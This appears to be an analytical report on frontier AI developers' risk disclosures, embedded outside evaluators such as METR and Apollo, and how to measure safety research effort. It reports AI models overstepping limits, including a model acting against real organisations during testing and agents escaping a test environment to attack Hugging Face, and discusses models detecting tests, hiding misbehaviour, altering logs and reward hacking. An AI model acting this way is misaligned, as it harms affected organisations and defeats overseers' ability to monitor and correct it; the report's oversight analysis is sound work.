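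This reply justifies leaving out the number, but not the vague wording. Anthropic could have written that its chief executive and some of its senior safety researchers share the concern, which anyone can verify. Mowshowitz is right about the sentence on existential risk, but his criticism applies much less to the warnings about Claude's part in safety research.

The law gives Anthropic little reason to say more about the risk of extinction. If AI killed everyone, people who had avoided Anthropic's shares would be no better off than those who had bought them, and nobody would be alive to sue. The threat of a lawsuit is a stronger reason to disclose smaller dangers, such as a cyberattack that bankrupts the company.

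### Risks to everyone else

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic describes harm only as a possible cost to itself. In a project with Oxfam, Chakravorti has compiled a register of 103 AI risks. Examples include a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud and a doctor in Poland whose skills declined from relying on AI. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in its risk section and does not mention the loss of skills.

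Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", identifying who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects, but Chakravorti finds that Anthropic describes its efforts more than its results.

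Anthropic could answer that a prospectus is for investors, and that the company tells the public about dangers in its system cards and risk reports. Several of Chakravorti's examples involve other organisations' systems. If people sue over harm that Anthropic causes, the harm becomes a business risk that belongs in the prospectus anyway.

But some harm never affects the company. A worker who slowly loses a skill may have nobody to sue, and Anthropic's risk reports cover catastrophes, not losses of that kind. Chakravorti's proposal would fill this gap if it covered harm from Anthropic's own products. The periodic report that Delaware requires would be an obvious place to disclose such harm, though the law doesn't require companies to give that report to anyone but shareholders.

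### OpenAI and Alphabet

Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It also told them that its mission took precedence over profit. These warnings were about investors' returns and didn't describe how the technology might harm anyone.

OpenAI has also been preparing a listing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a mostly satirical column, names Cooley and Wachtell as the law firms working on it. A prospectus would subject OpenAI to the same strict liability that Anthropic now faces, and this would cover OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in and of the alarms its staff received beforehand.

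Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, has long been a listed company and describes its risks in annual reports. In its report for 2018, it warned that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that might damage its brands and reduce demand. This warning is much older and milder than Anthropic's. Alphabet can also lawfully tell investors less than Anthropic can about a failed model or a long delay. It earns most of its money from advertising, so a setback that could ruin Anthropic might be a minor loss for Alphabet.

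## Outside reviewers with inside access

A developer decides what goes into its prospectus, system cards and risk reports, and readers can't see what it left out. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei called this the key step for making promises about the pace of development verifiable, conceding that a company's own account isn't enough.

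Outsiders can check a developer by testing a finished model, by reviewing the company's written argument that its models are safe, or by working inside the company with continuing access to its people and processes.

### What each check can detect

Testing a finished model doesn't depend on anything its developer has written. While testing Claude Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute caught it acting against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Testing works well for behaviour this common. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand tasks, 43 runs have only about a 4% chance of revealing it, but a company that gives the model a million tasks a month will run into the problem about a thousand times.

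Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes other limits. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. METR published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, twelve days before agents running on Sol and an unreleased prototype escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The prototype was mainly responsible, and METR could not have learned anything about it by testing Sol.

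Reviewing a written argument can expose bad reasoning. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also objected that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

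A reviewer can't assess a test result that the company left out. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft report in both redacted and unredacted form. Even so, METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Evaluators with continuing access can examine the systems and decisions that a report only describes. They can watch a model change during training, find out which alarms staff dismissed, and ask an engineer why. Two short visits have already uncovered new weaknesses. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research.

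Preparing for outside review can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found its fourth break-in while assembling records to share with METR. The company then widened its search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Even evaluators with this much access see only a sample, because a handful of people can't read everything that thousands of employees and AI agents produce. The company may also influence what the evaluators look at.

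### METR's reviews of the August risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Three METR researchers concluded on 20 October that this was probably right, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

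Their reason for agreeing will stop applying as models improve. A developer that relies on its models being too weak to cause a catastrophe has to make a new case for each more capable model, whereas an argument that its models are aligned, or that it would catch them misbehaving, might carry over to the next one. By the time the review appeared, METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

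The reviewers read an internal version of the report containing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could therefore have overestimated the monitoring. This doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the examples to protect its reputation.

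Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept its conclusions. A reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may still write more cautiously, although "far from adequate" does not sound cautious.

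METR had much more information when it reviewed another section of the same risk report. Anthropic gave it the private version of the report and extensive unpublished data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI's contribution to research.

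### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

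Anthropic says evaluators need to be experts in how tests can mislead and independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. They are supposed to see the safety information that Anthropic withholds, and publish their evidence and conclusions.

Amodei compares these reviewers to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is a good one for access, because people who spend months in a company learn how it works and which questions to ask. But it is misleading about power, because a bank has a legal duty to admit its supervisors and give them the records they request, and the regulator can order it to change its behaviour. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

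Legal power doesn't guarantee good supervision either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors identified some of the bank's weaknesses but did not do enough to make it fix them. METR's evaluators might also find a problem and fail to get it fixed, and they have no regulator to enforce their findings.

### OpenAI, Google and governments

Altman made a similar promise of employee-level access on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

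*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including whether they capture reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded.

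NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of partners. He thinks the pilots may plausibly satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. With a narrow assignment of four questions, six people may learn more in four months than if they tried to look at everything. But OpenAI had to agree to the questions, and may have turned down others.

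Outside review seems to have gone less far at Google DeepMind. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its partners in pilot risk assessments, but none of the three appears to have announced evaluators with continuing access. No government has placed supervisors inside a frontier developer the way bank regulators place them inside banks. In November, Amodei proposed legislation on auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law could make access harder to withdraw.

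### Payment, selection and publication

METR takes no money from developers for its risk assessments. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts access to models and free use of them from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably withstand a dispute with any one developer, but it still needs developers' cooperation for much of its work.

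Accenture's position is more awkward. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more than any other customer, and earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. If it published a damning report on Claude, some of its clients might ask why it had recommended the product.

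Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has stricter rules for people who review the company's risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with Anthropic staff. The company chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Version 3.4 of the policy predates the commitment to embedded evaluators, so it doesn't establish whether the Trust must approve those evaluators too.

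The RSP also lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must comment on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified and whether the missing text affected their disagreements with the company. In METR's November review, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether important findings depended on it. Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers can use this information to judge how much weight a review deserves, even if they can't see all the evidence.

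A developer can end most of these arrangements by not renewing them. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce already have end dates. Anthropic describes METR's access as continuing, but the commitment is voluntary. Expelling evaluators would attract attention, but answering their questions slowly or inviting them to fewer meetings might not. Evaluators could guard against this by regularly publishing which requests the company refused or left unanswered.

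### Compliance reviews and guarded answers

A compliance review, such as the roughly yearly one that Anthropic's RSP requires, checks whether a company followed its own rules. A reviewer could check, for example, whether a risk report came out on time, whether the right executives approved it, and whether enough employees received the full text. These questions have clear answers, so the review can be fairly quick. But February's risk report could have passed such a review even though METR found its evidence inadequate.

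In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing and verification for the larger questions. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and companies can learn from one another's methods.

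Compliance reviewers and embedded evaluators need staff to speak candidly, but staff have reasons to censor themselves. An engineer who admits a test was rushed may find the remark in a published report, where their manager can recognise it. Others may worry about embarrassing a colleague or lowering the share price. Staff may also put less in writing once they know outsiders can read internal messages, which would make the records less useful to everyone.

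California's SB 53 doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator, so an employee who confided only in METR's team probably couldn't rely on the act if their employer punished them for it.

Evaluators can help employees speak candidly by choosing whom to interview and meeting them without managers present. Interviewing many people also makes it harder to work out who said what. Evaluators can then compare the answers with records made before anyone expected a review. An employee may sincerely describe a test as thorough, but evaluators can check the logs to see how long it ran.

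### Reviewers and dissenters

A researcher who thinks the company's monitoring is weak may be unable to prove it publicly without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Unlike most journalists, an embedded evaluator can inspect the logs and publish a finding without identifying the person who suggested looking there. These suggestions also help evaluators decide where to look in a company far too big for them to search unaided.

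Outside evaluators working nearby might have helped on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the cybersecurity test after an alarm. An employee who disagreed could have asked the evaluators to look at the alarm that day. Nobody knows whether any employee did disagree, or whether OpenAI would have listened.

Employees who receive Anthropic's unredacted risk reports can also check the reviewers' work. They could tell if METR had overlooked something important or been too lenient with the company.

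False evidence will mislead both dissenters and reviewers if they both rely on it. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools used to observe these systems as carefully as they protect critical security systems. If a model altered its logs, a worried employee and a diligent evaluator might both conclude that nothing had happened.

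Outside reviewers may also share blind spots with company employees. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. People who know one another and worry about the same risks may overlook the same alternatives. Neither employees nor reviewers can stop executives who hear an objection, read a review that supports it and carry on anyway.

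### Cost, leaks, capture and false reassurance

Expense is a weak objection to outside review for the largest companies. Anthropic plans to invest an average of $200 million a year with Accenture, only slightly more than its daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Skilled people are harder to spare. Alignment researchers lose research time when they explain tests to evaluators, and few people outside the companies know enough to do the evaluations. Both the expense and the demand for skilled people would be harder on smaller developers, which is a reason to limit any legal requirement to the largest ones, as SB 53 does with many of its duties.

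Evaluators could also leak secrets or have them stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to public AI models, and in May had tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and computers, as OpenAI's pilots provide for, reduces this risk. Giving six more people access also adds little risk at a company where thousands already have some. The risk is greater if evaluators carry what they learn from one developer to another, even unintentionally, and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

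Another worry is capture, in which reviewers come to share the interests or outlook of the company they review. Gyges argues that METR's social ties would probably disqualify it if it had to meet the standards for financial auditors. The best reply is that METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate and severely criticised the August report, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But a reviewer can be tough on the questions it asks and still neglect others, and its published criticisms won't reveal that. Companies can reduce this risk by admitting evaluators with different backgrounds and funders. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra proposes, would also help outsiders notice questions that nobody had asked.

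Reviews might also make people feel safer than they should. A company could advertise METR's agreement that the risk was low and leave out its criticism of the argument. METR has said that it didn't mean to claim to be auditing companies or providing meaningful oversight, but "embedded evaluators" sounds like oversight to most people. Gyges writes that relying on METR looks like an attempt to evade real supervision.

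Without METR, though, the public would have had only Anthropic's word that the risk was low, and would not have learned that withheld examples cast doubt on its monitoring. The reassurance becomes false when people apply a verdict on July's models to later ones. Reviewers can make that mistake less likely by stating which models they assessed and what would change their minds, and legislators can avoid treating a voluntary review as a substitute for regulation.

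## How much of a developer's effort goes to safety research

Outside reviewers can judge the quality of a safety test, but the number of tests a company can run depends on the people and chips it gives its safety teams. Critics say developers put far too little into safety compared with capability, and developers say they put in a great deal. Both can cite accurate figures because there are at least four ways to measure the balance.

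A developer's safety effort can be measured by the share of its employees who work on safety, the share of its chips that run safety work, or the share of its published research that is about safety. It can also be measured by the share of a model's development time spent on safety testing and repairs before release.

### Seven true figures for one company

A hypothetical developer has 2,000 employees, including 800 researchers and engineers, 120 of whom work on safety. The company runs 100,000 chips, half to serve customers and half for research and training. Safety experiments use 2,000 of the research chips. Last year the company published 60 papers, 36 of them about safety. Its newest model took 40 weeks from the start of pretraining to release. Safety testing filled the last eight weeks, but engineers were still finishing the product for five of them, so safety testing alone delayed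 the release by three weeks.

| Measure | Calculation | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 120 of 2,000 employees | 6% |
| Staff | 120 of 800 researchers and engineers | 15% |
| Computing power | 2,000 of 100,000 chips | 2% |
| Computing power | 2,000 of 50,000 research chips | 4% |
| Papers | 36 of 60 papers | 60% |
| Time | 8 of 40 weeks | 20% |
| Time | 3 of 40 weeks | 7.5% |

Most of the company's published research is about safety, but safety research gets only 2% of its chips. Counting papers gives safety the largest share of any measure here because the company hides its best capability discoveries from competitors and has less reason to hide safety results. If it stopped publishing capability research, safety's share of its papers would rise to 100% without anybody doing more safety work.

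The figures for computing power could mislead in the other direction. A researcher who studies whether a model lies may need a few chips for an afternoon, while a pretraining run can use tens of thousands for months. A safety team with 2% of the chips might have all it can use, or it might spend half its time waiting for more. Only a record of the requests for chips that the company turned down would show which is true.

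Safety's share of a developer's resources can also fall while the amount grows. If a company triples its research chips and cuts safety's share from 6% to 4%, its safety researchers end up with twice as many chips. Whether they are better off depends on how much harder their job has become, which we can't learn from any measure of effort.

### Work that serves both purposes

All seven figures depend on agreement about which 120 people work on safety. Suppose another 80 people at the same company use 6,000 research chips to train models on human ratings of their answers, work that helps both safety and sales. If the company counts the 80 as safety staff, safety's share of researchers and engineers rises from 15% to 25%, and its share of research chips rises from 4% to 16%.

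Many other kinds of work are also hard to classify because they serve both safety and commercial ends. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers to work out what it is doing. Their tools might expose a model that hides its goals, or help an engineer find out why it keeps getting sums wrong. Monitoring can stop an AI agent from deleting a customer's files, which also makes businesses more willing to buy the agent. Guarding a model's weights keeps them from criminals and hostile states, but also from competitors, so a company unconcerned about catastrophe would still pay for some of this protection.

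The companies combine safety research and product work in their own teams. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team that studies the risks of AI models also develops the "ideal persona" for Claude. OpenAI has advertised for a safety researcher to develop controls that "reduce harmful actions while preserving useful autonomy". A good control of this kind would improve safety and also let customers leave agents running for longer.

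The usual approach is to classify work by its aim, but outsiders can't easily check a company's aims, and one project can have several. A stricter rule would count only work that a purely profit-seeking company wouldn't have paid for. That rule would measure how much a company gives up for safety, which many critics want to know, but it would exclude a lot of effective work. For example, a filter against requests for biological weapons works just as well if it also pleases customers.

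*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tried to separate safety from capability by measurement. The researchers gave each of dozens of models a single score for general ability, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the models' results on various safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of safe behaviour. Results on many of these benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability and with the amount of computing power used in training. One example was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. More capable models know more and do better on it, so a developer could improve its result just by training a bigger model and then present this as progress in safety. The paper calls this "safetywashing" and proposes that safety research pursue goals that can be separated from general ability.

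This is a good test of whether a company's safety research achieved anything beyond what making the model bigger would have achieved anyway, but it is a worse test of whether the model is safe. A model that misunderstands fewer instructions is safer in some ways, even if safety researchers played no part in the improvement. A benchmark unrelated to capability could also measure something trivial.

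Since 2024, models have become better at detecting when they are being tested. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that misalignment tests may therefore underestimate how badly models behave in practice. A more capable model might do better on a safety test because it recognises the test. But safety scores don't always rise with capability. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026, did poorly on alignment tests despite being one of the company's most capable models.

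### The 20% pledge and the teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety research's share of resources in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to working out how to control superintelligence. It gave its new Superalignment team four years to solve the problem.

The words "to date" fixed OpenAI's pledge at a fifth of the computing power it had obtained by July 2023, though the pledge was easy to mistake for a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the total. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so it could have kept its promise while providing most of it in the fourth year.

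The team lasted less than a year. In 2024, people told Fortune that it never received its promised fifth of OpenAI's chips and that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. Because the schedule was vague, the company may not have technically broken the pledge by the time the team ended, but if these accounts are accurate, the team had good reason to feel misled.

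OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. It said it was integrating the members more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model can find a problem early and may be able to change the training. But a separate team has a measurable budget and a leader who can object when it is cut. After the move, outsiders had no obvious way to check what had happened to the 20%.

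In the summer of 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had always promised, but it covers far more than research on controlling superintelligence. Depending on how OpenAI defines safety efforts, the 20% could include the filters that check customers' messages, or training on human ratings. The hypothetical developer above raises the share of its research chips counted as safety from 4% to 16% by reclassifying one team.

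OpenAI closed another group, Mission Alignment, early in 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams, and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments. The company described the change as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving firm and said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles.

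This closure is much weaker evidence of neglect than the end of Superalignment. Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, which isn't the same as developing ways to control models. Journalists had reason to call it a safety team, though, because OpenAI itself had described the team's work as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team's seven members were also a tiny part of OpenAI's staff. If they are still doing similar work, the share of staff working on safety hasn't changed.

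### What the available figures show

Counts of safety staff come mostly from people who have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and had lost nearly half of them. His estimate left out staff who worked on more immediate problems such as misuse. Anthropic may now be moving researchers to alignment, but outsiders don't know how many worked on it before, so they can't tell how large a change that would be.

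People count papers to gauge how much safety research developers do, probably because anyone can do it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024. That is fewer than three a month for the three companies combined, although the institute counted only work on large-scale accidents and misuse.

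Comparing companies this way is risky because they publish differently. Google DeepMind keeps an index of its papers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic put much of their work in blog posts, which they also use to promote products. Safety's share of the research posts on Anthropic's website seems to have fallen since 2023, while the share on OpenAI's has risen, though Anthropic may simply have begun to write more about its products.

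The most useful official figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development used about 12%. The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can do safety research too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that the 6% doesn't represent its whole effort on safety, because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model.

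The caveat is fair. The choice of week is a bigger problem, because a single week can't show a trend and this one was unusual. It ended the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and three days before Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. A week in August might have given a noticeably higher figure. Even so, Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety, and its estimate is well below the 20% that OpenAI's pledge led people to expect. The two percentages have different denominators, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic does less.

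OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, shows how the company used its chips when safety restrictions interrupted planned research. It describes two restrictions on reinforcement learning. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for experiments on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Measured over that period alone, safety's share of OpenAI's effort would have looked large. But the company also needed those improvements before it could return to normal training, so it is debatable how much of this was extra effort for safety's sake.

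OpenAI imposed the second restriction on 7 August, confining work on Astra to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, Astra's use of chips fell by a further 59.2%, but other models' use rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". It didn't report how many of the freed chips went to safety research. Restricting a dangerous model may therefore do little to change the balance between capability and safety research unless the company also decides who gets the chips.

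Spending is even harder to divide between safety and other work. Epoch AI, a research group, breaks down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else. It couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs, and none of its categories isolates safety. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI estimates the computing power that five leading developers use for research and for running models. Outsiders can therefore roughly estimate the total, but they need the companies' help to learn what share goes to safety.

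### AI agents and the balance of research

The share of staff working on safety is a less meaningful measure of effort when AI agents do much of the work. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October the figure was 5.7 per researcher. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate, rather than from stronger models.

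Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task here means doing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the figure partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution.

None of these figures separates safety work from capability work. OpenAI divides its agents' work into six phases, such as designing, building and analysing experiments, but building a test for deception and building a faster training method both count as building. The published results of OpenAI's survey of 101 people do not separate the two either. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If OpenAI published separate answers for safety and capability teams, readers would learn a good deal about which teams benefit more,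 with almost no downside for the company.

Capability research may gain more from AI agents than safety research does. An agent can try a hundred changes to a training method and keep whichever gives the highest score, but safety research often has no equally reliable score. As Chan and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether safety is improving when a model hides its misbehaviour, so the research may be harder to speed up. OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' judgement, and poor judgement is a larger handicap if the hard part of a problem is deciding what to measure.

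As agents do more of the research, safety's share of the effort also depends more on its share of computing power and less on its share of staff. At the invented developer, 15% of the 800 researchers and engineers work on safety. Suppose agents now run for three workdays for every day a person works, and the company divides them in the same way as its research chips, giving 4% to safety. Counting an agent's day as equal to a person's, the agents add the equivalent of 2,400 workers, of whom only 96 work on safety. Safety's share of all research labour falls from 15% to less than 7%, even though the division of staff hasn't changed. The real drop would probably be smaller, because a day of an agent's running time isn't worth a day of a person's work.

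This could also help safety research. Much of that research consists of writing code, running the same test thousands of times and reading logs, all of which agents can do. A company that wanted to double its safety effort could assign more agents to it in an afternoon, whereas hiring and training people takes months. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who no longer write routine code could spend more time on oversight, but might use that time to advance capabilities instead.

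Safety staff already have more to oversee. According to IT之家, Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviews actions afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Monitoring a growing number of agents could easily take up whatever time the agents save safety staff.

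The best outside measurement covers only capability. According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had not run a controlled experiment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. There is no comparable estimate for safety research, partly because there is no agreed baseline for its rate of progress.

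The arguments favour capability research for now, but no published data test them directly. OpenAI wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

### What a useful disclosure would contain

No frontier developer regularly publishes how many people work on safety, how much it spends on them or how much computing power they use over a full year. None reports how often it refuses its safety teams' requests for chips, how many weeks safety work alone delayed its releases, or how its agents' time is divided between safety and capability. Anthropic's estimate for one week in July is the closest any of them has come.

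A company could avoid much of the argument about definitions by reporting dual-use work separately. The invented developer would report 120 people working only on safety, 80 on work that serves both purposes and 600 only on capability. The corresponding numbers of research chips would be 2,000, 6,000 and 42,000. Readers could then include or exclude the middle group, and would notice if it suddenly grew. The company would need to keep the same definitions across reports and cover a whole quarter, so that nobody could choose a favorable week.

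Computing power is the best place to start when measuring how much of a developer's effort goes to safety research. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Records show when a chip ran and for whom, but researchers' time is harder to track because they can work on two things in one morning. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor the figures it has begun to publish. The evaluators could also check samples of the work that the company labels as safety research.

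A company can reasonably object to publishing exact chip counts, because rivals could use them to estimate the size of its next model. Percentages reveal much less. For the most sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. They consider headcount and the division of computing power relatively easy for a company to report, though someone would first have to build a system for classifying how the chips are used.

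Turning any of these shares into a target would be riskier. Anthropic has discussed reserving some computing power for safety work as one way to manage the pace of development. A company that had to reach 20% could get there by relabelling its dual-use work or by running large, pointless experiments. This is a good reason to publish some results alongside the effort. For instance, Chan and colleagues propose measuring oversight by telling a model to sabotage an experiment and counting how often the company's monitoring catches it. If a company doubled its safety team and still missed half of these attempts, readers would want to know both facts.

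Anthropic's planned series of annual public benefit reports would be a suitable place for such figures. The first, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), opens its assessment with the goal of solving the technical problems of AI safety. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. If lawmakers agree, they should ask for separate figures on safety and capability research, since faster research could be good or bad news depending on which kind it is.

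## The argument for making AI safer by building it

A company that warns of catastrophe and still uses most of its chips for capability work owes people an explanation. Anthropic has published the fullest one. Amodei calls it the "race to the top", the claim that a careful company at the frontier sets an example of better safety practices, and that competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to follow. In his November 2026 essay, he distinguishes this from hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one.

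The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI even if the careful company doesn't.
2. The way developers build AI changes how dangerous it is.
3. A company at the frontier can study the models that matter most, and can influence its rivals and the law.
4. These gains reduce the risk by more than the company increases it by speeding up the field.

If all four claims are true, a careful company lowers the overall risk by building frontier models. Amodei admits that the last two are in tension. A leading company has more influence, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

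### If one company stopped

The first premise is true if it means only that no single company can prevent powerful AI. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers would carry on. But one company can change how soon powerful AI arrives, and that also matters. Members of Anthropic's founding team helped to start the current race. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) credits them with leading the work on GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model.

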